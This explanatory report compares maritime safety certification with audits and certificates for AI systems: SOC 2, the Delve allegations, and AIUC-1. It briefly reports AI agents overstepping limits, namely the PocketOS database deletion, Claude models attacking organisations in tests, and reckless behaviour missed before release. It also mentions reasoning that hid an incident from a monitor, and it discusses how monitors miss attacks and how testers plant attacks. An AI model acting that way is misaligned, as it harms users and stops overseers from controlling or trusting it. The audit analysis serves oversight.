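Mok and colleagues did one of the longest studies, using 32 years of accident records from Korean waters. They divided the records into four eight-year periods, the first before the Code. On their weighted figures, Korean merchant ships had an average of 143.1 accidents a year in 1989–1996, then 132.5, 123.8 and 126.9 in the later periods. These differences were not statistically significant (p = 0.46).

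The Code could have helped even if total accidents stayed flat, if something else, such as busier waters, was causing more accidents among all vessels. Mok and colleagues therefore compared the merchant ships with Korean fishing boats, to which the Code doesn't apply. The merchant fleet's accident trend was significantly better in all three comparisons between periods.

That result is weaker than it looks. The researchers acknowledge that the fishing industry also went through complex social and economic changes. They sorted the years within each period from most accidents to fewest before pairing them. This removes much of the ordinary variation between years, so the test probably overstates how significant the difference is.

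The worldwide trend is clearer. After adjustment for fleet growth, merchant ships had about 189 fewer serious accidents a year in 2005–2012 than in 1997–2004, and the number fell by about another 80 a year in 2013–2020. But comparable world records begin only in 1997, so they can't show the trend before the Code.

Less serious accidents in the Korean merchant fleet rose from 665 in 2005–2012 to 1,051 in the next eight years. Better reporting could explain part of the rise, because a safety code that encourages people to report accidents may increase the recorded number even while it prevents accidents.

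Mok and colleagues also summarise some shorter studies with more favourable results. Noh and Kim found a 12.1% decrease in accidents among Korean ships subject to the Code over the seven years from 1998. Tzannatos studied 268 Greek-flagged ships between 1993 and 2006 and found 12.2% fewer accidents with human causes after the Code than before it.

Port inspectors can detain unsafe foreign ships. Their detention rate also fell, from 3.7% in 2012 to 2.4% in 2019, according to Lloyd's List Intelligence, a shipping data company. The company counted 56% fewer ship losses in 2020 than in 2012, but accidents relative to fleet size hardly changed. It credited several causes, including better construction and tighter supervision, so these figures don't isolate the Code's effect either.

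This evidence is consistent with a modest benefit but doesn't prove one, largely because most merchant ships had to adopt the Code within a few years of each other. A regulator introducing certificates for AI systems could get better evidence by starting with a randomly chosen half of the companies. Researchers could then compare incidents in the two halves, if both had to report them.

To improve how auditors apply the Code, the IMO panel recommends that they examine ships in person except in exceptional circumstances, watch crews carry out drills, and make sure that companies properly correct the faults found in audits. It also wants flag states to supervise the societies more closely and the Code to include explicit requirements for managing change. An equivalent code for AI companies would need such requirements from the start, because changes to prompts and settings caused problems at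 Anthropic and xAI.

### Control rooms on shore

In May 2026 the IMO adopted the MASS Code, a safety code for cargo ships that operate remotely or autonomously. The code took effect on July 1 but is voluntary, according to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships operating with little or no human*. Cyprus Mail's *IMO sets course for autonomous ships with first global safety code* (2026) reports that the IMO expects to adopt a mandatory version by July 2030 and bring it into force in January 2032.

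The full text is in IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on its 111th session* (2026). Under the code, a ship should have a safety certificate that lists the control rooms that may operate it. A control room should have a separate certificate for each ship it operates, which also records how well its connection to the ship performs. Flag states, or societies acting for them, issue both certificates after testing the ship and the control room together, and surveyors return every year. The company's safety management system should also cover the control room.

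Major changes call for an additional survey. Such changes may include software updates that could affect compatibility, security or stability, or a change in how the company plans to use the ship. A flag state that has approved a control room's operators to handle one ship may need to review that approval when the company adds a second. Under a similar rule, Waymo might have to justify its staffing again each time its fleet grew substantially.

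Much of the guidance on control-room design concerns alerts. Where practical, one situation should produce only one alert, with enough information for the operator to understand the consequences and decide what to do. A workstation that covers several ships should sort the alerts by ship and let the operator pass some of them to a colleague. An abnormal situation involving more than one ship should count as an alarm. A similar rule for cars would cover the San Francisco power cut, which stopped Waymo cars across the city.

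The code is also meant to prevent confusion over who is in control. Only one location should be able to control a ship at a time, and both the ship and the control room should display which location has control. The override for the navigation system should be simple, immediate and independent of that system.

Remote operators should be at least as qualified as STCW requires. They also need training in remote operation and time to learn the particular ship. At any given time, one master is responsible for each ship and may work from the control room if nobody is on board. Operators should have enough time to understand the situation before they take over a watch, whereas Waymo's operators usually have only seconds.

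The communication link should keep its full capacity after any single failure. If capacity drops, the link should send the most important data first. If the link becomes inadequate, the ship may have to enter a fallback state, in which it avoids causing harm until normal operation can resume. This state is planned and risk-assessed in advance. A driverless taxi needs one too, because stopping in the road can cause harm.

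The code contains few numbers. It calls for "sufficient" staff and "adequate" connectivity but doesn't set a maximum delay or a number of ships per operator, so much depends on the flag state. Classification societies provide some of the missing detail. DNV, a Norwegian society, introduced class notations for these ships in 2025. A notation is a label on a ship's class certificate showing that the ship meets additional requirements. DNV's notations distinguish between remote control, decision support, supervised autonomy and full autonomy. Lloyd's Register and Japan's ClassNK have published their own guidance.

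The code is too new for accident data to show whether it works. Before making it mandatory, the IMO plans to collect data from ships that use it, publish regular summaries and consider whether to change the starting date. Researchers should then have better evidence about this code than they have about the ISM Code.

### Why DNV wants continuous checks for AI

DNV also assesses AI systems in other industries, including energy and healthcare. In October 2023 it launched DNV-RP-0671, a recommended practice for checking AI-enabled systems throughout their life. DNV's *Recommended practice for assurance of AI-enabled systems* describes companion documents on data, sensors, algorithms and digital twins, which are computer models of physical equipment.

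DNV's conventional certificates normally last three to five years because mechanical and electrical systems degrade slowly. According to Hydrocarbon Engineering's *DNV launches new recommended practices for industrial AI*, DNV argues that an AI system can change within milliseconds and that each new data point could invalidate such a certificate.

This argument fits AI systems that keep learning from their sensors better than it fits language models, whose weights don't change when users send messages. DNV's conclusion still applies to chatbots and coding agents, mainly because companies keep changing the software and settings around the model.

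In March 2026 DNV set out a fuller approach in a position paper, *Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*. According to the company's announcement, DNV (2026), assessors first describe the whole system, including the people and equipment that the AI interacts with, because examining the AI component alone would miss some risks. They then divide the risks into manageable parts and link each safety claim to evidence and assumptions. Monitoring and regular updates keep the evidence current.

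For example, the online shop claims that no refund above $100 goes out without approval. Its evidence might include a test of the permission check, a log of changes to the limit, and measurements of how carefully operators read requests. If an engineer raises the limit to $1,000, that claim should immediately be marked as unsupported in the log. The shop would then have to restore the limit or produce new evidence. A separate claim about customers' personal data could stand, so the shop would not need to repeat the entire audit after every change.

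DNV has a financial interest in recommending continuous assurance, because DNV would earn ongoing fees from it. A year-round relationship could also make it harder for an auditor to give a client bad news, which is already a concern in shipping.

### When the shipowner chooses the surveyor

Under IACS's definition, shipowners and shipbuilders may not control a classification society, and the society may not have interests in them. But shipowners pay for the surveys and can move to another society. If a surveyor insists on replacing steel that a competitor would accept, the society may lose the customer. People in the industry call switching for this reason "class hopping".

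The *Erika*, a tanker built in 1975, broke in two off Brittany in December 1999 and spilled about 20,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil. The Italian society RINA had taken over classification of the ship from Bureau Veritas the year before. French courts later convicted RINA over the pollution, finding that it had renewed the ship's certificate after an inadequate inspection. France's highest court upheld the conviction in 2012.

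The American Bureau of Shipping (ABS) classed the *Prestige*, another ageing tanker, and surveyed it in May 2002. That November, a storm damaged its hull off north-western Spain. It sank six days later and spilled more than 60,000 tonnes of oil. Spain sued ABS in New York, but an American appeals court ruled in 2012 that Spain didn't have enough evidence that ABS had been reckless. The sinking alone doesn't prove that the survey was bad, because even a careful surveyor can miss a weakness.

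Management certificates created a further conflict of interest. According to the Baird Maritime column, several societies sold companies help with their ISM systems and then certified those same systems, sometimes setting up separate companies to make the two services look independent. If so, they were auditing their own work.

After the *Erika* disaster, the European Union tightened its supervision of classification societies and set up the European Maritime Safety Agency, which inspects them. The European Commission assesses each EU-recognised society at least once every two years. Societies previously risked only losing customers, but the Commission can now fine them up to 5% of their relevant turnover or withdraw their recognition.

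Port inspectors provide another check because shipowners don't choose them. The Paris Memorandum of Understanding, a group of port authorities in Europe and the North Atlantic, publishes a performance rating for each society. The rating depends on how often inspectors detain ships for faults they attribute to the society. It affects how often inspectors examine the ships the society certifies, so an owner who picks a lenient society may face more inspections.

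Transfer rules make class hopping harder. Under EU law, the old society must give the new one the ship's complete history, including overdue surveys and conditions of class. The new society can't issue certificates until the owner has dealt with everything overdue. IACS members also have their own transfer agreement.

A simple calculation shows why the history matters. Suppose that each society has a probability p of wrongly passing an unsound ship, that their errors are independent, and that an owner can secretly approach k of them. The chance that at least one passes the ship is

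1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 0.1 and k = 5, this is about 0.41, so a 10% error rate becomes a 41% chance of getting a certificate. If every refusal goes on the ship's record, the next surveyor knows where to look, and trying again helps the owner much less.

These rules reduce the conflict of interest but do not remove it. An owner can complete the overdue repairs and still move to a society it expects to be more lenient, or to one of the many organisations outside IACS. Software companies also choose and pay their auditors. If an AI company could drop a strict auditor without telling the next one why, even competent auditors would offer less protection than expected from their individual error rates. A shared register of refused, suspended and withdrawn certificates would be a cheap way to prevent that.

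### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

The capsizing of the *Herald of Free Enterprise* and the AWS outage are fairly close parallels. The ferry's doors and Amazon's access controls both worked as built, but nobody had made sure that the doors were shut or that the controls were set correctly. This is a good reason for certification in both industries to cover more than the machine.

The technical side of classification is harder to copy. Surveyors can measure a steel plate's thickness with ultrasound, and engineers can calculate the load it will bear. Nobody has an equally dependable way to measure how an AI model will behave, and Anthropic's tests before release missed how reckless Claude Mythos 5 could be. The societies also have more than two centuries of experience with ships. People who attack AI systems, unlike the sea, look for weaknesses, so a published list of tests could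 help them find what the tests leave out.

A ship is also easier to track than an AI system. Its IMO number stays the same when its name or flag changes, so its records can stay linked to it. AI systems have no similar number. A registry could give each deployed system a permanent one and record its audits, suspensions and incidents under that number. Privately run copies of published weights would still be difficult to register.

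Ship and AI certification differ most in enforcement. Every trading ship has to enter a port, where inspectors can board it and stop it from leaving. Insurers and cargo owners also care whether a ship is in class. An AI service can reach customers in another country without passing through a similar checkpoint, and a company that lost a voluntary certificate could keep serving them without interruption. For such a certificate to matter, someone the company depends on would have to require it. Large customers, insurers and cloud providers could do this through their contracts, as long as they checked that the certificate was still valid.

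## How a SOC 2 audit tests a company's safeguards

Large American companies often won't buy an online service until the seller shows them a SOC 2 report, in which an independent accountant gives an opinion on the seller's safeguards. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) introduced these reports in 2011 and sets the criteria for them. SOC stands for System and Organization Controls, and "controls" is the accountants' word for safeguards.

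A SOC 2 report is an attestation, although sellers often advertise it as "SOC 2 certification". In the Journal of Accountancy article *The risks of quick‑turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know*, Amy Pawlicki, a vice president at the AICPA, explains that a licensed accountant has to sign the report and that it gives the same level of assurance as an audit of financial statements. She objects to certification badges because they imply that every company went through the same examination.

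### Five categories and the company's own promises

The criteria appear in AICPA's *2017 Trust Services Criteria for Security, Availability, Processing Integrity, Confidentiality, and Privacy* (2020). An examination can cover any one of the five categories in the title or any combination of them. Suppose a software vendor runs refund agents, like the one described earlier, for 200 online shops:

| Category | What the criteria address | Example at the vendor |
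|---|---|---|
| Security | Protection against unauthorised access, disclosure and damage | A stranger can't log in to the operator console |
| Availability | Whether the system is available for use as promised | The agent keeps answering during a sale |
| Processing integrity | Whether processing is complete, valid, accurate, timely and authorised | Each refund goes out once, for the right amount |
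| Confidentiality | Protection of information that the company must keep confidential | One shop can't see another's sales figures |
| Privacy | How the company collects, uses, keeps, discloses and deletes personal information | Customers' addresses disappear when the vendor said they would |

A set of common criteria applies to all five categories, and security needs no others. These criteria cover how the company is run, assesses risks, controls access to its systems, and operates and changes them. Each criterion comes with "points of focus", suggestions about what to look at. An auditor doesn't have to check every point, and managers may replace those that don't suit the company. The AICPA revised the points of focus in 2022 but left the criteria unchanged, according to *Trust Services Criteria (TSCs) for SOC 2 Reports* (Colby, 2023).

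Many of the criteria require safeguards to be good enough "to meet the entity's objectives". In a SOC 2 examination, these objectives are the company's commitments to its customers, usually made in contracts or public statements, and what the system must do to keep those commitments. The AICPA notes that the availability category sets no minimum level of performance. A vendor that promises to be online 95% of the time could therefore get as favourable an opinion as one that promises 99.9%.

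### Who writes which part

The vendor's managers write a description of the system, including its services, software, staff and safeguards. They sign a claim that the description is accurate and that the safeguards meet the chosen criteria, and the auditor gives an opinion on that claim.

In a Type I report, the auditor gives an opinion on the description and the design of the safeguards. A Type II report adds an opinion on whether the safeguards worked throughout a stated period, and it describes each test and its result in detail. A Type I report dated December could be accurate without revealing the eleven-day lapse in the online shop's refund limit, but an auditor preparing a Type II report on the full year might find it.

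A SOC 3 report includes an opinion on operating effectiveness but leaves out the detailed tests, so readers can't tell how thoroughly the auditor tested anything.

The vendor in the example rents its servers from a cloud company and its model from an AI developer. Open Exam Prep's *17.4 Service Organization Exceptions and User Controls* (2026), a study guide for accountants, explains the two ways a report can treat such subcontractors. The inclusive method includes their relevant safeguards in the report, while the carve-out method describes their services but excludes their safeguards. If the vendor carves out the AI developer, its auditor won't examine how the developer controls changes to the model or the software that runs it. Such an audit would not have covered the faults in Anthropic's serving software in 2025.

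The vendor can also leave some safeguards to its customers. It might state that each shop sets its own refund limit and closes the console accounts of staff who leave. SOC 2 reports list an average of 8.9 customer safeguards, according to a 2024 benchmark study summarised in Mondaq's *The evolution of SOC reporting*. The vendor's auditor doesn't check whether the shops do any of this, so the vendor's report would still be accurate if one shop set its refund limit to $10,000.

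SOC 2 audits of Cursor and Railway could easily have missed the credential used to destroy the PocketOS database. Each company could have argued that customers are responsible for storing their own tokens safely, and its auditors would then have had no reason to search a PocketOS developer's machine.

### One safeguard, from promise to exception

Suppose the vendor promises that a second engineer approves every change before it reaches production. This promise comes under change management, where the AICPA expects a company to follow a controlled process and prevent unauthorised changes. According to Wolf & Company's *Key Updates to Trust Services Criteria for SOC 2 Reports*, under the 2022 points of focus people also should not approve or test their own work.

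The auditor first checks the design with a walkthrough of one change. The design looks reasonable so far, since the release software blocks anything without an approval, except through an emergency route for repairs.

Next, the auditor needs a complete list of the year's changes. It should come from the release software, because a list from the tool where engineers request approval would omit any change that nobody submitted for approval. The May 2025 change to Grok's prompt was made without the required review, so no sample of reviewed changes could have included it.

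The release software lists 1,200 changes, and the auditor picks 25 at random. For each one, the auditor checks the records to confirm that someone other than the author approved it before release. Of the 25 changes, 24 met this requirement. The other did not, because an engineer released a repair at 2 a.m. and a colleague approved it at nine the next morning.

The auditor reports that one of the 25 changes went live before anyone approved it. This is an exception, a case where the safeguard did not work as the company described. The vendor's managers may add a response, perhaps that their emergency procedure allows late approval. Open Exam Prep warns that such a response does not automatically resolve the exception. The auditor still has to consider the exception's cause, frequency and severity, and its effect on the criterion.

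A sensible next step would be to look at every emergency repair that year. If a colleague reviewed each one within a day, the auditor might conclude that the vendor still met the criterion. If a third were never approved, the auditor should probably qualify the opinion by stating that the vendor fell short on this point. A favourable opinion can therefore accompany a list of exceptions, and customers who read only the opinion will miss the exceptions.

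### The chance that a sample finds a failure

If a safeguard fails in a fraction p of cases, a random sample of n cases contains at least one failure with probability

1 − (1 − p)^n

The table gives this probability for two sample sizes, and the sample needed for a 95% chance:

| Failure rate | 25 cases | 59 cases | Cases needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 72% | 95% | 59 |
| 1% | 22% | 45% | 299 |
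| 0.1% | 2.5% | 5.7% | 2,995 |

The formula assumes that the total number of cases is very large. With only 1,200 changes, the chances are slightly higher.

If all 25 changes had been in order, the auditor could have said with 95% confidence only that the failure rate was below about 11%, so more than 130 of the 1,200 changes could still have lacked an approval. This result is still useful for a routine safeguard because engineers make changes every day, each change leaves a record, and most unapproved changes do no damage. The main danger is that people stop bothering with approvals, and if they skip one in five, a sample of 25 has a 99.6% chance of including a skipped one.

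The auditor may not need to sample here, because software can compare all 1,200 releases with their approvals and list every mismatch. Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility* describes tools that accountants already use to connect to a client's systems and collect evidence automatically. The comparison would not show whether the approver read the change, so the auditor would still have to look at some approvals closely.

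Auditors need a method other than small random samples to test safeguards against rare dangerous actions. Suppose the vendor's agents make a million tool calls a year, and 1,000 of them are requests that would cause serious harm, such as deleting a shop's order records. The permission check stops 95% of these, so 50 go through. Those 50 are 0.005% of all tool calls, so a random sample of 25 calls has about a 0.12% chance of including one. The auditor would almost certainly report no exceptions, although the safeguard failed 50 times and each failure could have been as bad as the deletion at PocketOS.

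The auditor could instead plant dangerous requests in a copy of the system. The check misses 5% of dangerous requests, so 59 planted requests have a 95% chance of exposing a failure. This sample is about a thousand times smaller than one drawn from all calls, most of which are ordinary. The method works only if the planted requests resemble real ones, and Liu found the same difficulty with testing models.

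### Harmful outputs, agent permissions and monitors

An AI company with a clean SOC 2 report may have good control over staff accounts, releases and backups. These safeguards matter for AI products too, as the unauthorised change to Grok's prompt showed.

A SOC 2 examination mostly doesn't cover harmful output. The closest category is processing integrity, which covers whether a system does what it is for without error. But the company can leave that category out, and if it is included, the auditor judges the results against the company's own promises. For example, the auditor can test a vendor's promise that refund amounts will be correct, but if the vendor has promised nothing about what its agent says to customers, the agent could insult them for months without the auditor reporting an exception.

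Those promises are also made to customers, and the people an AI system harms may not be customers. The organisations that Claude models attacked during security tests had no contract with Anthropic covering those tests, and the children at the school bus in Austin had no contract with Waymo. A company could publish a commitment to the public and ask its auditor to examine it, but it has little commercial reason to do so when the report is for business customers.

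The criteria on access could cover an agent's permissions, because an agent uses credentials as an employee does. The safeguards the company lists determine whether the auditor looks at those permissions. If the list covers only employees, the auditor might check that managers approved new accounts and that former employees lost theirs. The vendor could then pass even though its agent held a key that could delete every shop's data.

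The AICPA's criteria do not prevent the auditor from trying out the agent's credentials, since managers can customise the points of focus. An auditor could have done this at PocketOS.

A monitor's accuracy is harder to check with the usual tests. Suppose the vendor claims that a monitor examines every tool call and that a reviewer handles every alert within a day. The auditor can confirm from the settings that the monitor is on, then pick 25 alerts and check how quickly someone handled them. Both claims may be true even if the monitor misses half of all attacks. Missed attacks produce no alerts, so they can't appear in the sample. To measure the miss rate, the auditor has to plant test attacks.

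A clean report also describes a period that has ended, and an AI product could change every week after that. If a vendor's report runs to June and the vendor switches to a new model in August, a customer reading the report in October learns about safeguards around a different product. Mondaq's *The Delve scandal*, a legal commentary, suggests that customers ask what has changed since the auditor's tests and whether the systems they depend on were in scope or carved out.

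These gaps exist partly because companies choose what to include, and a determined vendor could write much stronger promises into its description. But a customer would have to read two vendors' reports closely to notice that one had tested its agent's permissions and the other hadn't. Standards written for AI, such as AIUC-1, try to give companies less choice about which safeguards to include.

### The allegations against Delve

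All of this assumes that the auditor tested the safeguards. In 2026, anonymous critics alleged that the compliance company Delve had produced hundreds of reports on safeguards that nobody had properly tested.

Delve, founded in 2023, sells software that helps companies prepare for SOC 2 and similar audits. It promised to have them ready in days and reached a valuation of $300 million. In late December 2025, several hundred of its clients received an anonymous email saying that a Delve spreadsheet with links to their audit reports was publicly accessible, and that the reports were fraudulent. *Delve* (DeepDelver, 2026), published in March, analyzes the leaked files. Its pseudonymous writer worked for one of these clients and had compared notes with people at others.

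DeepDelver examined 494 SOC 2 reports and found the same sentence about device security in 493 of them. The 259 Type II reports among them had identical tests and conclusions. Some drafts contained the auditor's conclusions before the client had supplied a description of its company. DeepDelver also alleged that Delve's software offered clients ready-made minutes of board meetings that never took place, and that Delve marked employees as having completed training and security checks they had not done.

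Shared wording in companies' descriptions of their safeguards proves little, because many small software companies use similar tools and start from the same template, but identical results are harder to explain. All 259 Type II reports stated that one safeguard could not be tested because there had been no significant changes to people, roles or responsibilities during the period. Even if each company independently had a 95% chance of having no such change, the chance that all 259 had none would be about two in a million (0.95^259).

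Delve denied the allegations. In December, its chief executive told clients that the reports were valid, that human error had made the spreadsheet public, and that it linked to drafts. According to WeMoral's *Delve sold fake compliance then called the whistleblower a hacker*, the company later said that independent, licensed auditors issue all final reports and that its templates are not evidence. The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026) reported that the founders, in a video on April 3, called the posts a "coordinated smear campaign" and the work of a malicious attacker. Accorp, an audit firm whose licence number DeepDelver found in the drafts, has denied any affiliation with Delve, according to Development Corporate.

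Delve's point about drafts would be a good defence if the auditors later replaced the standard conclusions with their own. Anyone with access could check by comparing the drafts with the signed reports and asking the auditors for their working papers. If the conclusions match, the working papers should show which changes, accounts or incidents the auditor examined.

Y Combinator, the start-up programme that had backed Delve, removed the company from its directory. Y Combinator's chief executive, Garry Tan, said the programme had asked Delve to leave because trust had broken down. Hills, who reported this, called the allegations "still contested". Delve said it would continue operating and offered its clients free repeat audits and penetration tests, according to a news story on Infinity Compliance. WeMoral, which sells whistleblowing software, reports that a class action naming Delve was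 filed in a Californian federal court on April 21. No court appears to have ruled on the allegations as of early December 2026.

### Why one report can look convincing

Accountants warned about this kind of problem before DeepDelver's analysis appeared. In February 2026, members of the AICPA's SOC 2 working group told the Journal of Accountancy that software vendors were promising reports within weeks or even hours and sending the work to networks of small audit firms. Terry O'Brien, a member of the group, said any five reports from some of these firms look the same apart from the client's logo. The group also warned that a rushed auditor may rely too much on inquiry, which means accepting what the client says.

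As with classification societies, the company being audited pays the auditor. A software vendor that refers hundreds of clients to one audit firm adds to the pressure to be lenient, since the firm could lose all of them by being strict with one. Journal of Accountancy's *SOC engagements* sets out ethics guidance for such deals, under which any arrangement that limits an auditor's ability to set the scope and timing, obtain evidence or report deficiencies can threaten the auditor's independence.

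A customer who receives a single copied report may see nothing wrong with it, because the copying becomes obvious only when the report is compared with other clients' reports. SOC 2 reports are restricted to readers such as customers who know the service, but in Delve's case a leak made the comparison possible. DeepDelver adds that quite a few large customers never opened the report and only recorded that one existed.

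Accounting firms also undergo peer review, in which outside accountants inspect their past work. The AICPA told reviewers in May 2026 that looking at one SOC 2 file is often not enough, according to Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*. When the warning signs are present, reviewers may pick about five files from different partners and compare them with one another and with earlier years. If the risk assessments, sample sizes and tests are identical because the firm didn't adapt them to each client, the work does not meet professional standards. The AICPA planned to contact the leaders of these reviews starting June 1.

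Five files should be enough to expose a firm that copies most of its reports. A reviewer can notice copying only if the sample includes at least two copied reports. If half of a firm's reports are copies, five random files include two or more of them 81% of the time. If only a tenth are copies, the chance falls to about 8%. Software could compare all of a firm's reports in minutes, as DeepDelver did with the leaked ones, and the AICPA could ask firms to submit their reports for that purpose without making them public.

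An AI certifier could do the same with its own auditors' reports. It would be suspicious if fifty different agents had been tested with the same planted requests and produced the same results.

### Do companies with SOC 2 reports have fewer breaches?

Pawlicki argues that companies without working safeguards risk a costly breach. This is a reason to have safeguards, but it doesn't show how much an audit improves them. Comparing breach rates at companies with and without SOC 2 reports wouldn't settle the question either. Large companies probably attract more attacks and are also more likely to need a report, which would make the reports look useless. Companies with careful managers may have fewer breaches and also get audited sooner, which would make the reports look better than they are. Audited companies may also notice breaches that others miss, which would raise their recorded breach rate.

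A better study would follow companies before and after their first Type II report and compare them with similar companies that got theirs a few years later. It could also check whether companies with more exceptions in their reports later have more breaches. If they don't, the tests may be measuring the wrong things.

Poor audits would make it hard for even a careful study to measure the benefit of thorough ones. Suppose 4% of companies without a report have a breach each year, and a thorough audit cuts this to 2%. If half of all reports are boilerplate and have no effect, companies with reports will have an average breach rate of 3%. Researchers would conclude that an audit prevents a quarter of breaches, when a thorough one prevents half. To tell thorough audits from boilerplate ones, they would need to read the auditors' tests, which means persuading companies to share confidential reports.

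## Certificates written for AI systems: AIUC-1, ISO/IEC 42001 and the EU AI Act

A company can get a clean SOC 2 report on an AI product without anyone testing what the product's agent does. Two newer standards deal with AI directly. An AIUC-1 certificate covers an individual AI agent, while an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers how a company manages its AI work. The EU AI Act is a law that divides duties among companies that provide AI models, those that provide AI systems and those that use the systems.

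The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a venture-backed start-up that also sells insurance for AI agents, launched the AIUC-1 standard in 2025. In July 2026, it submitted *Response to Consultation* to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. The submission argues that assessing only the underlying model cannot show whether a company has adequate control over the agent it built. AIUC discloses a commercial interest in outside assessments, but the harness experiments described earlier support its point.

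### What AIUC-1 requires

The version of July 15, 2026 has 51 requirements in six domains:

| Domain | Requirements | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Data and privacy | 8 | Limit the data an agent can reach according to its task |
| Security | 10 | Prevent agents from acting beyond their authority |
| Safety | 12 | Have outsiders test for harmful outputs every three months |
| Reliability | 4 | Restrict unsafe tool calls |
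| Accountability | 15 | Name someone to approve each type of change |
| Society | 2 | Guard against use of the agent for cyber-attacks |

One of AIUC's examples is an agent that tries to pay a refund without authority. The company running the agent should restrict it to approved tools, check the details of each tool call before executing it, cap refund amounts and log every call. At least every three months, outside testers should try to make the agent exceed its authority. At the online shop, a tester could request four refunds of $85 on one order and find that the agent pays all $340 without approval.

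Some safeguards are optional, including human approval of sensitive tool calls and sandboxes for code the agent runs. AIUC also describes several entire requirements as optional: flagging high-risk outputs for human review, monitoring the agent across its risk categories, and letting people pause or stop it. This makes sense for an agent whose code can never pay more than $100. But the online shop pays larger refunds once an operator approves them, and it might earn a certificate without an auditor examining that approval. AIUC's advice to banks is stricter than its standard. It recommends that staff be able to pause an agent and that someone test whether the pause works.

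Under the accountability domain, a company has to list the changes that need formal approval and name an approver for each. AIUC's examples include a different model, a material change to the system prompt, an added or removed guardrail, and any change that moves evaluation scores by 10% in either direction. The length limit that Anthropic added to Claude Code's prompt lowered one evaluation score by 3%, so it would have needed approval only if someone had judged one added line to be a material change. For banks, AIUC suggests a longer list of changes that should lead to a new assessment, including changes to transaction authority and approval thresholds. Under that list, raising the shop's refund limit to $1,000 would clearly call for a new assessment.

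AIUC also advises banks to rely on records of what an agent did and to treat the agent's written reasoning as an unverified explanation. Companies should probably keep both, because written reasoning hid one of Anthropic's incidents from its offline monitor but revealed another.

### From gap assessment to certificate

Schellman (2026), an American audit firm, became the first accredited AIUC-1 auditor in February 2026. Schellman's *What is AIUC-1* (2026) describes a process that usually takes four to eight weeks:

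1. AIUC collects the client's policies, technical documents and test procedures, and looks for gaps.
2. AIUC helps the client close those gaps.
3. AIUC tests the agent with simulated attacks.
4. The auditor examines the evidence and decides whether the client meets the standard.

AIUC then reviews the material and issues the certificate. The accounting firm Sensiba (2026), which gained full accreditation in November, says the auditor has to review production code, configuration and logs. An auditor at the shop could therefore compare the refund limit in the running system with the one in the written policy.

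A safeguard that the client adds in the second step may be only a few weeks old when the auditor examines it. A first certificate is therefore weak evidence of operating effectiveness, even if it shows that the safeguards are well designed.

The thousands of simulated attacks draw on real incidents and cover prompt injection, data leaks, unsafe tool calls, invented facts and harmful outputs. If 3,000 attacks were split equally among 30 kinds of failure, only 100 would target the refund limit. If all 100 failed, the tester could say with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 3% of such attacks would succeed (1 − 0.05^(1/100)). The company has to document the results and its response, but the published requirements set no maximum failure rate, so a buyer would need to read the results to know how well the agent did.

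An AIUC-1 certificate is valid for 12 months, provided the agent undergoes technical tests at least every three months, according to Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification*, a guide from a certified vendor. If one-day tests are held 91 days apart, a fault that lasts d days has a d/91 chance of being present on a test day. That is about 12% for the shop's eleven-day lapse and about 4% for the four days of Claude Code's length limit. DNV's recommended practice for AI calls for checks throughout a system's life, which would shorten the gaps between tests. An AIUC-1 auditor could also read the log of changes made since the last test.

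Companies tend to announce their certification. Fieldguide (2026), which makes AI software for auditors, did so in May, and *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reported a financial software company's certification in November. Buyers need more detail than an announcement gives. Lenny Zeltser, a cybersecurity executive, points out in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that the standard doesn't define "AI agent", so the vendor decides which agent to certify and with which tools and data. He advises buyers to find out exactly which model versions, tools and data flows the audit covered. He also suggests asking for the latest quarterly results, because the certificate reflects only the annual audit.

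AIUC's advice to banks contains a good template for a public record. It lists the configuration the assessor examined, the version of the criteria, the date and scope of the tests, any open findings, and whether approval is current, conditional or suspended. If AIUC published this for every certified agent, a buyer could see whether a vendor had changed models since the last test.

### When the certifier also sells insurance

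*Lovable gets AI agent certification backed by Lloyd's insurance* (Stan, 2026) reports that customers who use a certified agent get insurance through Lloyd's of London against the failures the standard is meant to prevent. AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, helps clients prepare, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. Zeltser cites Zack Korman's argument that this creates conflicts of interest at every step, and compares it with credit ratings, where companies pay the agencies that rate them, an arrangement that contributed to inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis.

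AIUC's founders reply that the insurance gives them a reason to be strict, because AIUC would directly bear losses on certified agents. Ship classification, which insurers also started, is a precedent for this.

How convincing the reply is depends on how much of each loss AIUC bears. Suppose AIUC would earn F a year in fees and premiums from a doubtful agent. Compared with a sound agent, this one has an extra chance Δp of causing an insured loss of L, and AIUC bears a share s of that loss. Certifying the agent loses money for AIUC only if

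s × Δp × L > F

In a hypothetical case, F is $40,000, Δp is 2% and L is $5 million. If AIUC bears the whole loss, its expected cost is $100,000, so it should refuse the certificate. If it bears a tenth of the loss and other insurers bear the rest, its expected cost is $10,000, so it makes money by being lenient. The other insurers would then have a strong reason to insist on strict tests, but they would need to know how AIUC runs them.

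Insurance also rewards AIUC only for preventing losses that lead to claims. An agent that wrongly refuses thousands of small refunds could cost shoppers a lot in total, but few would bother to claim.

AIUC's help with preparation is harder to defend, because AIUC later tests the safeguards it helped the client design. Some classification societies faced the same criticism. ISO/IEC 17021, the standard for bodies that certify management systems, prohibits those bodies from consulting on such systems. Schellman says it only assesses and gives no advice. This keeps the audit separate from the preparation, but AIUC still runs the tests.

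In October 2026 the AICPA, the accountants' body behind SOC 2, partnered with AIUC on a new assurance certification (Bramwell, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, 2026). The certification combines SOC 2 with AIUC-1, according to The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026). The backing of an established professional body may make buyers more willing to trust AIUC-1. Having a laboratory with no stake in the fees or the insurance repeat a sample of AIUC's tests would do more to reduce the conflict of interest.

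### Requirements that a document can satisfy

Zeltser also criticises the fact that documentation alone can satisfy some requirements in the safety and society domains, which deal with matters of judgement. He is clearly right about the society domain. Its two requirements concern the use of an agent for cyber-attacks and for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A company can meet both by supplying the model developer's own test results. Filters and monitoring for such misuse are optional.

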